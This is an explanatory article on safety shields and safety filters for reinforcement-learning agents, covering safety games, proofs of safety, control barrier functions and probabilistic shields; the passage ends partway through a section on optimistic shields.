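# Safety shields: what they guarantee at each step and what they leave open about performance

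## What a safety shield does and what is asked of it

A safety shield is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a forbidden state. The agent may be a robot's controller, a drone's navigation software, or an untrained learning program. The shield needs a model of how the environment responds to actions and a safety specification, which states what must never happen. It needs no information about how the agent chooses actions, so its guarantee can cover good and bad agents alike but leaves open whether the agent completes its task.

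### States, actions and rewards

Most work on shields describes the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). In the usual notation, given in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), an MDP has a set of states S, an initial state s₀, a set of actions A and a transition function P. The states are the situations the agent can be in, and the actions are the moves it can make. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each state.

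A very small MDP illustrates most of what follows. A track has six cells in a row, numbered 0 to 5. Cell 0 is a cliff and cell 5 is the goal. The agent starts in cell 1 and moves one cell left or right per step, and its moves never fail. An episode ends when the agent enters cell 0 or cell 5. Entering cell 5 earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state. The notation π(a | s) stands for the probability that policy π picks action a in state s. "Always go right" is a policy on the track, and so is tossing a coin in every cell. An untrained policy is a policy before any learning: a uniform random choice, for example, or a neural network with its initial weights. A rollout is one run of a policy, in the environment or in a simulator, from the start of an episode to its end. (Control engineers also speak of "rolling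 out" a model when a controller simulates a few steps ahead before it acts, which is a different thing.)

The return of a rollout is the reward the policy collects over the episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and smaller values make later rewards count for less. The policy and the environment may both be random, so the return can vary between rollouts. Researchers therefore judge a policy by its expected return, E[G]. On the track with γ = 1, the return is 1 for a rollout that reaches the goal and 0 for any other. The expected return then equals the success rate, the share of rollouts that reach the goal. "Performance" means either expected return or success rate.

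### Why trial and error called for shields

In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know P or R at the start. It tries an action, receives the next state and a reward, and over many episodes shifts its policy towards actions that brought more reward. On the track, an agent that learns this way learns that the cliff is dangerous by going over it. This is harmless in a simulator, but with a physical machine it may destroy the machine or hurt someone.

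The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes three ways to address unsafe actions: penalize them in the reward, add a separate cost function that the agent must keep low, or block them at run time. With a penalty alone, the agent learns only after the damage is done, and even an agent that acts on the best of its knowledge may choose an unsafe action. A shield blocks unsafe actions from the first step of the first episode because it relies on a model rather than on experience.

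Somebody has to supply that model, though. Pranger and Könighofer, who develop software for computing shields, say reinforcement learning researchers have made little use of shields so far mainly because of the modelling effort and the lack of tools that fit into the usual Python workflow.

### Pre-shields and post-shields

Without a shield, the environment passes its state to the agent, the agent returns an action, and the environment executes it. A shield can enter this loop before or after the agent's choice.

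A pre-shield reads the current state s before the agent chooses an action, and gives the agent a set of allowed actions, σ_pre(s), to choose from. In cell 1 of the track the set is {right}, and in cells 2, 3 and 4 it is {left, right}.

A post-shield acts after the choice. It reads the state s and the proposed action a, and outputs the action that the environment will execute:

σ_post(s, a) = a, if a is an allowed action in s
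σ_post(s, a) = f(s, a), otherwise

The function f supplies the fallback action. Pranger and Könighofer let the user choose f. The fallback can be one fixed safe action, such as braking, or the least risky action available, or the allowed action that the agent rates highest. The shield on the track is a post-shield that executes "right" when the agent proposes "left" in cell 1 and lets every other action through. The intervention rate is the share of steps at which a shield changes the proposed action.

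*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) derives both forms from one "maximally permissive" strategy, a rule that lists every action after which the system can still stay safe. A pre-shield gives the agent this list, and a post-shield checks the agent's proposed action against it. The choice between them therefore does not affect the safety guarantee, but it can affect behaviour. For example, an agent might pick uniformly at random in a state with three actions, one of them unsafe. With a pre-shield, it takes each of the two safe actions half the time. With a post-shield that always replaces the unsafe action with the same safe one, that safe action occurs two thirds of the time and the other one third. In cell 1 of the track, only one action is safe, so both shields lead to the same action.

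The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield usually depends on convenience. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* names two widely used algorithms, proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, that have versions that do this. A post-shield can be added to a finished policy that nobody intends to change.

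A violation is an entry into a forbidden state, and the safe region is the largest set of states from which some choice of actions avoids violations for ever. On the track, the safe region is cells 1 to 5, everything except the cliff. In general, it can be much smaller than the set of states that are not forbidden. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. A shield's permissiveness is how much it allows. A maximally permissive shield blocks only actions that could take the system out of the safe region, so it never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Computing the safe region and proving that a shield built on it works are separate problems.

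### From hardware to learning agents

The word "shield" in this sense comes from hardware verification. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) studied reactive systems, such as chips, which continually respond to inputs with outputs. Engineers would like to prove that such a design always satisfies its critical properties, but often they cannot because the design is too complex to check or comes from another company without its source code. Bloem and colleagues proposed attaching a small component that monitors the design's inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would break a critical property.

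Their example is a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may contain sensors, pedestrian buttons and complex code to keep traffic moving. The shield enforces three rules: the two roads never have a green light at the same time, both have a red light when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both are briefly red before green switches from one road to the other.

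A component that kept both lights red forever would satisfy all three rules but make the crossing useless. Bloem and colleagues therefore required "minimum interference" as well as correctness, meaning that the shield should change the design's output only when it must, and then as little as possible. Earlier methods of enforcing rules at run time halted the program, inserted or suppressed actions, or delayed actions until they proved safe. These methods were unsuitable for a chip, which has to produce an output at every step, without delay and without knowing future inputs. A moving robot faces much the same constraints.

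In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied shielding to a learning agent instead of a hardware design. They computed the shield in advance from a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. They described shields that act before the agent chooses an action ("preemptive" shielding) and shields that act after it ("post-posed" shielding). The shield was meant to enforce the specification both during and after learning, however slowly the agent learned. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points to similar ideas in supervisory control theory, a framework from the 1980s in which a high-level controller may disable actions of a lower-level one, and in independent work by Fulton and Platzer, who used a theorem prover for a similar purpose.

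Control engineers developed much the same device and call it a "safety filter". Hsu and colleagues define it as an automatic process that monitors a system at run time and modifies its intended control action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. They divide it into a monitor, an intervention scheme and a fallback policy. States and actions in this field are usually continuous, such as positions and motor torques, so a filter can adjust a command slightly, whereas a shield on the track can only replace it with another. The two vocabularies have begun to mix. For example, *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews a method called model predictive shielding as one safety filter among several.

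| Term | In work on shields | In control engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | unsafe states | failure set |
| Safe region | winning region | maximal safe set, viability kernel |
| Maximally permissive | minimally interfering | least restrictive |
| Pre-shield | preemptive shield, action mask | – |
| Post-shield | post-posed shield | safety filter |

### Staying safe and doing the task

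Anyone who builds or buys a shielded system wants to know whether it ever enters a forbidden state and whether it does its task well. Evidence about one question is easy to mistake for evidence about the other, and a distinction from the theory of computer programs helps to separate the two questions.

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a property as a set of executions, which are infinite sequences of states. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. If an execution violates it, the violation occurs at an identifiable point, and nothing later can undo it. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. Any finite sequence of states can be continued so that the good thing happens, so no finite sequence can show that the property has failed. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property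 and a liveness property.

On the track, "the agent never enters cell 0" is a safety property, and one step left from the start breaks it. "The agent eventually reaches cell 5" is a liveness property. An agent that has moved back and forth between cells 2 and 3 for a thousand steps has not broken this property, because the agent could still go right and reach cell 5.

Shields suit safety properties because a violation happens at a particular step, and the shield can block the last action before it. A safety property can also span several steps, as in Alshiekh and colleagues' example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it has opened. The designer then adds the relevant history to the state, here the time since the valve opened, so that closing the valve too early leads to a forbidden state like any other.

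*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that any intervention on behalf of a liveness property may be premature, because the agent might have satisfied the property by itself a little later. A shield can still keep the agent out of states from which the property can no longer be satisfied. For example, it can stop a drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination. A guarantee that the drone will arrive still depends on an assumption about the agent, such as that it keeps trying every action the shield allows.

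Reaching a goal becomes a safety property when it has a deadline. For example, a run permanently violates "the agent reaches cell 5 within 20 steps" once it has used 20 steps without arriving. Designers can therefore move part of the task into the safety specification, but the shield will then allow fewer actions. With a deadline of four steps, the minimum needed from cell 1, the shield would have to block "left" everywhere, and the agent would have no choices to make.

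Performance also differs from liveness. A liveness property is true or false of a single execution, whereas expected return is an average over many. A delivery robot that always arrives, but only after wandering for a week, satisfies the liveness property of eventual arrival but performs poorly.

The literature on shields mostly treats the separation of safety from performance as an advantage. Alshiekh and colleagues draw a clear boundary between safety and correctness and the quality of the learned policy, and Hsu and colleagues note that a designer can build a filter without knowing the task. But such a filter gives no information about how well the agent will perform the task. Hsu and colleagues remark that one can keep a robot from failing catastrophically by not turning it on. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that post-shields guarantee by design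 that only safe actions reach the system, though they may lower performance by forcing a safe but inferior course of action. A proof about the model can establish safety before the agent acts, but an estimate of performance has to be for a particular policy running with a particular shield.

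## Building a shield that holds at every step

The simplest shield blocks an action when the next state would be forbidden. This is enough on the six-cell track, because the agent can turn round in any cell, but it fails for anything with momentum. An action that breaks no rule now can still steer the system into a state from which failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

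### A car that cannot stop in time

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall. Its state is a pair (d, v), where d is the number of free cells between the car and the wall and v is the speed in cells per step. At each step the agent brakes, coasts or accelerates, which changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, and the car then moves forward by its new speed. The speed stays between 0 and 4. The car crashes if d falls below 0.

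At d = 2 and v = 2, coasting takes the car to d = 0 without a crash, but its speed is still 2. Even if it brakes at the next step, its speed only drops to 1, so it moves one more cell and hits the wall. A shield that checked only the next state would let the car coast, and one step later it would have no safe action left to allow. Braking at d = 2 is safe because it brings the car to d = 1 with speed 1, and braking again stops it there.

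A car that brakes at every step from speed v moves v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on down to 0, which adds up to v(v − 1)/2 cells. No other sequence of actions stops the car in less space. The safe region is therefore the set of states with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. At speeds 0 to 4, the car needs at least 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6 free cells.

Looking a fixed number of steps ahead only helps if the number is large enough. At d = 5 and v = 4, a car crashes on the third step even if it brakes as hard as it can, so a shield that checked for only two crash-free steps would accept this state. A designer can work out a car's stopping distance by hand, but in most systems a program has to compute the safe region from a specification and a model.

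### Writing down what must never happen

The car's specification is a set of forbidden states, those with d < 0. A rule that spans several steps, such as the three-second valve rule, requires the state to include some history. Alshiekh and colleagues supply this history with a safety automaton, a small state machine that reads the agent's action and some facts about the environment at each step and moves to an error state when the rule is broken.

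The valve controls the inflow of a hot water tank that holds 100 litres, and the agent opens and closes it. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The three-second rule, which limits wear, applies to closing the valve as well as to opening it. Alshiekh and colleagues write such rules in linear temporal logic, in which G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". One of the rules for the valve is:

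G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

In words, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for two more steps. Existing algorithms turn a formula like this into an automaton, which here must track how recently the valve changed.

The designer then pairs the automaton's state q with the environment's state s. The pair (q, s) is forbidden whenever q is the error state, so the rest of the construction needs only a set of forbidden states.

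### Modelling everything that could happen

A guarantee that rules out every violation depends only on which next states are possible in an MDP, not on their probabilities. Let Post(s, a) be the set of states that can follow action a in state s under the model. The model is conservative if this set includes every state that could follow in reality. Any extra states in the set can make the shield stricter, but they cannot make it unsafe.

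*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the change with a delivery drone in a windy city. When the drone flies north from a certain cell, it reaches the cell to the north with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it diagonally into a building. The conservative model drops the two probabilities and keeps both outcomes. The article also treats a second drone in the airspace as if it were trying to cause a collision. A shield computed from that model works however the second drone behaves.

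The model can also leave out details that don't affect safety. The drone's model can omit the temperature and the delivery address, because neither affects whether the drone hits a building. For the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues use only the bounds on the flow: 1 to 2 litres per second come in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second goes out. The agent's task is to save energy, and nobody knows in advance how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level, but the shield can be computed without that information. The amount of computation depends on the specification and the coarse model, however complicated the rest of the environment is.

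### Solving the safety game

The program that computes the safe region treats safety as a game between the agent and the environment. In state s the agent picks an action a, and the environment then picks any state in Post(s, a). The agent wins if the game never reaches a forbidden state. The agent moves first because a drone, for example, has to choose its direction before the next gust arrives.

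The algorithm starts with every state that is not forbidden and repeatedly removes the states from which the agent cannot be sure of staying in the set:

W₀ = all states that are not forbidden
Wᵢ₊₁ = all states s in Wᵢ that have some action a with Post(s, a) ⊆ Wᵢ

The procedure stops when a round removes no states, and the remaining set is W. If there are finitely many states, it must stop, because every earlier round removes at least one.

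For the car, suppose the distance d is at most 20, which gives 105 states with no crash. The table shows the smallest distance that survives at each speed.

| | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| After round 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Round 1 removes the six states from which the car must crash at the next step. Round 2 removes three more, from which every action leads to a crash or to one of those six. Round 3 removes the state with d = 5 and v = 4. Round 4 removes nothing, and the 95 remaining states are those with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

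The algorithm never removes a state from which the agent could have stayed safe. Let C be the set of all states from which some strategy avoids every violation, whatever the environment does. No state in C is forbidden, so C lies inside W₀. In each state of C, the first action of the safe strategy can lead only to states from which the rest of the strategy is safe, so those states are also in C. Therefore, if C lies inside Wᵢ, it also lies inside Wᵢ₊₁, and no round removes a state in C.

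A program can avoid scanning all the states in every round. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes computing the set of dangerous states, starting with the forbidden ones and working backwards. When a state joins the set, the program marks as unsafe every action that could lead to it. Once all of a state's actions are marked, that state joins the set too. The program processes each transition once, so the running time is linear in the size of the game. The water tank's game has 602 states. The same article reports that current methods can handle billions of states, although real applications may need far more.

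### Reading off the allowed actions

The shield allows an action if every state that could follow it is in W:

σ_pre(s) = {a : Post(s, a) ⊆ W}

A post-shield uses the same set to check proposals and to choose its fallback action. In either form, the difficult computation is finished before the agent starts, so at run time the shield only looks up the current state.

A new speed w is allowed if the car would still be in the safe region after moving w cells, which means d − w ≥ w(w − 1)/2, or d ≥ w(w + 1)/2. A speed of 1 needs one free cell and a speed of 2 needs three, so the car at d = 2 and v = 2 may only brake.

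The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed for the water tank stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in while none flows out. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which 3 litres could drain away. The limits of 93 and 4 litres follow from the flow rates and the timing rule; nobody wrote them into the specification.

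The shield may block an action that would have caused no violation. In one state of the tank's game, "close" would be safe if the water level stayed the same for a second. The shield still blocks it because the model also allows the level to fall, which could lead to a violation.

### Proving that the shield holds

The shield guarantees that every state of an episode lies in W if the episode starts in W, the model is conservative, and the environment executes only actions that the shield allows. The proof is by induction over the steps.

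The initial state s₀ is in W by assumption. Suppose the state sₜ at step t is in W. This state has at least one allowed action, because otherwise the algorithm would have removed it before stopping. The shield can therefore offer an action or find a fallback. Let aₜ be the action the environment executes. Since aₜ is allowed, all of Post(sₜ, aₜ) lies in W. Since the model is conservative, the next state sₜ₊₁ is in Post(sₜ, aₜ) and therefore in W. By induction, the system never leaves W, and since W contains no forbidden state, no violation occurs.

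This proof doesn't use the reward function, the discount factor or any fact about learning. It uses the policy only as the source of a proposed action, however that action was chosen. The policy may be random, depend on the whole history or change from one step to the next. The guarantee therefore also holds during training, when the policy keeps changing. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) has a main theorem about both safety and the performance a learner can reach, and it states the safety part for any sequence of policies produced by any reinforcement learning algorithm.

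The proof assumes little about the policy, so it holds even for a reckless driver. Suppose the car starts at rest with d = 20, and at each step the agent proposes the highest speed it can reach. A post-shield uses braking as its fallback, or staying put if the car is at rest. The first five proposals pass, and the car moves at speeds 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, which leaves six free cells. The shield overrides the next four proposals and brakes the car to 3, 2, 1 and 0, so it stops against the wall with d = 0. From then on the agent proposes speed 1 at every step, and the shield blocks it each time.

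The shield checks one action at a time, but the proof covers all later steps. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a simple local mechanism that guarantees global safety. It works because W contains only states from which it is possible to stay safe at every later step. The faulty shield at the start of the section also checked one step at a time, but it only checked that the next state was not forbidden, and some states that are not forbidden have no safe way out.

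### Why the shield blocks no more than it must

The induction would also work for a much stricter shield. It requires only a set that contains no forbidden states and in which every state has an action guaranteed to keep the system in the set. The states in which the car is at rest form such a set, and a shield built on it would keep the car parked forever.

W gives a better shield because it is the largest set of this kind. If the shield blocks action a in state s, then a could lead to a state outside W, which is either forbidden or was removed in some round i. From a state removed in round i, every action could lead to a state that is forbidden or was removed earlier. With bad luck, a violation could therefore occur within i steps, whatever the agent did. Once the agent has taken action a, nothing it does later can guarantee safety.

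So if a policy is certain never to cause a violation, the shield blocks none of its actions in any state the policy can reach. This makes the shield maximally permissive.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove the same property in a slightly different way. For any action that the shield blocks, they construct another environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far. If the agent took the action in that environment, it would have a positive probability of violating the specification whatever it did afterwards. The shield has the same model and observations in both environments, so it has to block the action in both.

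Oh and colleagues argue by contradiction that no policy can avoid failure with certainty from a state outside the maximal safe set. If one could, adding the states from which it is safe would produce a larger safe set, which is impossible because the set is already maximal.

Heck and colleagues say a shield has "strong safety" if it turns every policy into a safe one, and "strong permissiveness" if it leaves every safe policy unchanged. The classical shield described here has both properties when the specification tolerates no risk. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield cannot always have both when the specification tolerates some risk.

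However, the shield is the most permissive one only for the model it was given. Suppose the designer thinks the road may be slippery and assumes that a moving car may slide one cell further than its speed at any step. The algorithm then requires 2, 5 and 9 free cells at speeds 2, 3 and 4, instead of 1, 3 and 6. If the road is actually dry, the shield will brake earlier than necessary, and a designer who wants it to interfere less has to find out more about the road.

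### Filters for continuous states and actions

A program cannot go through continuous states one by one, but the safety filters of control engineering use the same induction. Each filter relies on a controlled invariant set, which is a set of states in which the system can always remain. The three main families of filters differ in how they describe this set and what they compute while the system runs.

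**Reachability-based filters** replace the yes-or-no question of whether a state is safe with a number. Hsu and colleagues start from a margin g(x), which is negative when state x is a failure. It could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The safety value V(x) is the smallest margin that the system will ever have if the controller does its best and disturbances such as wind do their worst. It satisfies

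V(x) = min{ g(x), maxᵤ minₑ V(F(x, u, e)) }

where u is the control, e is the disturbance and F gives the next state. The maximal safe set consists of all states with V(x) ≥ 0. In the car example, with g equal to the distance d, the value is V = d − v(v − 1)/2, the number of free cells that would remain after an emergency stop. At d = 2 and v = 2 it is 1. Coasting would lower it to −1, whereas braking keeps it at 1.

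A program computes V in advance, using a backward recursion much like the rounds of the safety game. At run time, the filter evaluates V at the worst state that could follow the proposed control. If the value is at least 0, the filter allows the control. Otherwise, it switches to the safest control. Like the shield, this filter is as permissive as possible. V is difficult to compute because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. They also warn that if a policy keeps pushing against the boundary of the safe set, the filter can switch on and off rapidly, which produces jerky motion.

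Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but the guarantee then no longer holds. Oh and colleagues tried this on two simulated driving tasks with 40 and 72 sensor readings. A filter based on the learned value function led to fewer violations than two training methods without a filter, but did not prevent them all.

**Control barrier functions** avoid the computation of the maximal safe set. The designer supplies a function h that is at least 0 on some smaller safe set. The filter then limits how fast h may fall:

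ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under control u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the boundary, only slowly near it, and not at all on it. At each control cycle, the filter solves a small optimization problem to find, among the controls that satisfy the condition, the one closest to the proposed control. For many mechanical systems the condition is linear in u, and quadratic programming, a standard method, solves the problem quickly.

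Suppose a robot's motor sets its speed directly. Let h be the robot's distance from a wall in metres, and let α(h) = h. The condition then limits the speed in metres per second to the distance in metres. If the policy proposes 3 m/s at a distance of 2 m, the filter reduces the speed to 2 m/s. The robot slows down smoothly as it approaches the wall, whereas a switching filter would let it drive at full speed until the last moment.

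The hard part is finding h. The distance to the wall no longer works as h if the motor controls acceleration, because a robot that reaches the wall at speed cannot stop at once. A valid h has to include something like the stopping distance. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* notes more generally that satisfying a geometric constraint now does not ensure that some control can prevent a later violation. According to Hsu and colleagues, existing methods for finding valid functions tend to work only for restricted classes of systems and scale poorly. Where V is smooth enough, it can serve as h, but the designer then has to compute V.

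**Predictive filters with a backup plan** need a backup policy and a small set of states known to be permanently safe, such as standing still away from obstacles. They do not need a description of the full safe set in advance. At each cycle, the filter simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy. If the simulated path avoids all failures and ends in the known safe set, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it executes the backup policy.

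This method, called model predictive shielding, also relies on induction. When a check fails, the filter can fall back on the plan that passed an earlier check, which is still safe from the current state. For the car, the backup policy is to brake until it stops. At d = 2 and v = 2, the simulation of "coast, then brake" ends in the wall, so the filter rejects coasting. Because braking is the best backup here, the filter allows the same actions as the shield computed from the safety game. A worse backup policy, such as braking only at every other step, would make the filter intervene more often.

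Other predictive filters search for a new plan at each cycle instead of relying on a fixed backup policy. The plan's first action must be as close as possible to the proposed one, and the plan must avoid failure and end in the known safe set. The filter executes the first action and then plans again. If it finds no new plan, it can continue with the last one that worked. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies this method to racing cars, where the filter must pass or modify each command in real time while the car drives close to its physical limits.

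The choice of what to simulate can strongly affect performance. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* compares model predictive shielding with a method called gatekeeper, which checks whether switching to the backup policy would be safe at any later moment. In one simulation, a robot has to pass through a narrow hallway with an obstacle that moves faster than it can. The backup policy is to retreat into a recess in the wall. Model predictive shielding left the robot's own controller in charge for 55.3 per cent of the time, and the robot kept retreating and never reached its goal. Gatekeeper left the controller in charge for 87.5 per cent of the time, and the robot waited for the obstacle to pass and then reached the goal. These are averages over five trials in a single scenario, but the cause is general. Model predictive shielding rejected safe actions because the backup policy could not yet take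 over safely after them.

Filters that simulate or optimize while the system runs have to finish before the next command is due. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that they need recent state estimates with justified error bounds, and a fallback for when the optimization finds no solution. Hsu and colleagues point out that a proof in discrete time covers only the moments when the filter acts. An engineer who uses such a filter on a moving machine must also make sure that the machine stays safe between those moments.

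## Stating the guarantee when some risk is unavoidable

The safety game is useful only if the agent can stay safe with certainty, and a little randomness can make that impossible. Suppose the six-cell track is slippery, and each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.1. Either action in cell 1 can send the agent over the cliff, so round 1 of the algorithm removes cell 1. Either action in cell 2 can lead to cell 1, so round 2 removes cell 2. Later rounds remove cells 3 and 4 in the same way, leaving only the goal in the safe region. The agent starts outside that region, so the proof does not apply and the shield has no action to offer.

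On the slippery track, an agent that always goes right falls off the cliff in only about 11 per cent of rollouts, and no policy does better. A designer who can accept that risk needs a weaker specification, which requires the probability of reaching a forbidden state at any point in the episode to be at most ν. On this track, a threshold of 0.15 is achievable, but 0.1 is not.

The weaker specification depends on the transition probabilities, while the safety game required only the possible next states. It also applies to all the runs a policy could produce, so one run that ends at the cliff does not violate a threshold of 0.15. Most of the difficulty with probabilistic shields comes from having to enforce this property of the policy with access only to the current run.

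### How small risks add up

The obvious approach is to limit the risk at each step. Suppose that every step carries a risk ε of a violation, given that none has happened yet. The agent then gets through n steps safely with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so

probability of a violation within n steps = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, the result is 0.095 for 100 steps, 0.63 for 1,000 steps and 0.993 for 5,000 steps. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in less than two minutes, so a system in which each action is 99.9 per cent safe can still usually fail within two minutes. If episodes have no maximum length, the probability of a violation approaches 1 for any constant risk per step, however small.

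A designer can derive the risk limit for each step from a limit on the whole episode. To keep the total risk over 1,000 steps at or below 0.01, it is enough to limit the risk at each step to 0.00001, since the total can never exceed the sum of the risks at each step. This bound holds for every policy, but the per-step limit can be stricter than necessary. If an agent needs one manoeuvre with a risk of 0.005 and takes no other risk, its total risk stays below 0.01, yet the shield would block the manoeuvre.

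### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed judging an action by how its risk compares with that of the safest action available, because in some states every action is dangerous and a fixed limit could leave the agent with no allowed action.

The comparison needs a measure of risk that looks beyond the next step. Let m(s) be the smallest probability of ever reaching a forbidden state from state s, over all policies. It is 1 in a forbidden state. In any other state,

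m(s) = minₐ m(s, a), where m(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) m(s′)

and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The number m(s, a) is the risk for the rest of the episode if the agent takes action a now and acts as safely as possible from then on. A program can compute these numbers before the agent starts.

The δ-shield allows action a in state s if

δ · m(s, a) ≤ m(s)

The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, with δ = 0.5 it also allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one, and with δ = 0 it allows every action. The safest action is always allowed, so the shield never blocks every action. Jansen and colleagues store the risks in a table, which lets the designer change δ while the system runs.

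The δ-shield provably leaves m(s) unchanged in every state, which means that it never removes the safest policy. This guarantee covers the lowest risk an agent could achieve under the shield, but it doesn't limit the risk a careless agent will take. The slippery track shows how large the gap between the two can be. Going left is between 8 and 9 times as risky as going right in each of cells 1 to 4, so a shield with δ = 0.5 blocks "left" everywhere. With δ = 0.1, the shield allows "left" everywhere, and an agent that always goes left falls off the cliff in more than 99.9 per cent of rollouts.

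A counterexample from Heck and colleagues shows that the problem isn't just a badly chosen δ. It amounts to a car passing three junctions. At each of the first two, the driver can cut across, with a 0.1 chance of a crash, or wait, with no risk. At the third, the chance of a crash is 0.1 whatever the driver does. The threshold for the probability of a crash over the whole trip is 0.2.

| First junction | Second junction | Probability of a crash | Within the threshold? |
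|---|---|---|---|
| wait | wait | 0.1 | yes |
| cut | wait | 0.19 | yes |
| wait | cut | 0.19 | yes |
| cut | cut | 0.271 | no |

At each of the first two junctions, cutting across has a risk of 0.19 and the safest action has a risk of 0.1. If δ is at most 0.526, a δ-shield allows cutting across at both junctions, and a driver who cuts across both exceeds the threshold. If δ is larger, it blocks cutting across at both, even for drivers who would have done it only once. The right decision at the second junction depends on what the driver did at the first, which the δ-shield doesn't record.

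Heck and colleagues also prove that for every δ and every risk threshold ν strictly between 0 and 1, the δ-shield is too permissive in some models and too restrictive in others. Take ν = 0.1 and δ = 0.5. If the safest action has a risk of 0.1 and another has a risk of 0.14, the shield allows the riskier one, although nothing the agent does afterwards can bring the total risk back to 0.1. If one action has no risk and the other has a risk of 0.1, the shield blocks the risky action because half of 0.1 is still more than zero, even though no policy in that model can exceed the threshold.

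To avoid this second problem, Heck and colleagues also tested an additive version of the δ-shield. In a simulated power-management task, an agent trained without regard to safety reached a forbidden state with probability 0.479. Even with a threshold of 0.01, the additive shield allowed all of the agent's actions, so this probability did not change.

### Why no shield can have both strong guarantees

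A shield that keeps a record can do better, but every shield has limits. In the framework of Heck and colleagues, a shield may use the entire history of the run and the policy's current probability of choosing each action, but not what the policy would do elsewhere. Here, a shield is strongly safe if it keeps every policy within the threshold ν, and strongly permissive if it never changes a policy that already meets the threshold. For every ν strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues give a five-state model in which no shield is both.

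In the version for ν = 0.5, the agent moves at random from the initial state s₀ to s₁ or s₂, with probability 0.5 each. In either state it has two actions, "safe", which leads with certainty to a harmless final state, and "fatal", which leads with certainty to the forbidden state.

| Policy | Action in s₁ | Action in s₂ | Probability of a violation | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fatal | fatal | 1 | no |
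| B | fatal | safe | 0.5 | yes |
| C | safe | fatal | 0.5 | yes |
| D | safe | safe | 0 | yes |

Suppose that some shield has both strong guarantees. Strong safety requires it to change policy A in s₁ or in s₂.

Policies A and B reach s₁ by the same path and propose the same fatal action there, so the shield receives identical inputs. If it changes A's action, it must also change B's. But B meets the threshold, so under strong permissiveness the shield must not change B's action.

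If the shield leaves A's action in s₁ unchanged, it must change the fatal action in s₂. It then also changes that action for policy C, which proposes it after the same path. C meets the threshold too, so the shield again violates strong permissiveness. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such shield exists.

Changing the first step extends the argument to other thresholds. For ν = 0.1, suppose the first step takes the agent to s₁, to s₂ and directly to the forbidden state with probability 0.05 each, and otherwise to the harmless state. One fatal choice then brings the total probability of reaching the forbidden state to exactly 0.1, and two bring it to 0.15.

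More computing power or a better model would not help, since the proof already assumes the shield has a perfect model. A program that could inspect the policy's behaviour in both states would tell A from B, but its decisions would then depend on the particular policy, and it would have to inspect the policy again after every training update.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues therefore define two shields that keep one strong guarantee and weaken the other. Both keep a running total along the path taken so far, but they differ in their assumptions about the paths not taken.

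The optimistic shield assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible on every other path. It adds up how much riskier the agent's choices have been than the safest ones:

incurred risk = Σ Pr(hₖ) · (m(sₖ, aₖ) − m(sₖ))

Here hₖ is the path up to step k, and Pr(hₖ) is its probability under the choices made so far. The weighting is needed because a dangerous choice in a state the agent rarely reaches adds little to the policy's total risk. For a policy that chooses at random, m(sₖ, aₖ) becomes an average over its possible actions. The shield allows a choice as long as the incurred risk stays within ν − m(s₀), the difference between the threshold and the safest policy's risk.

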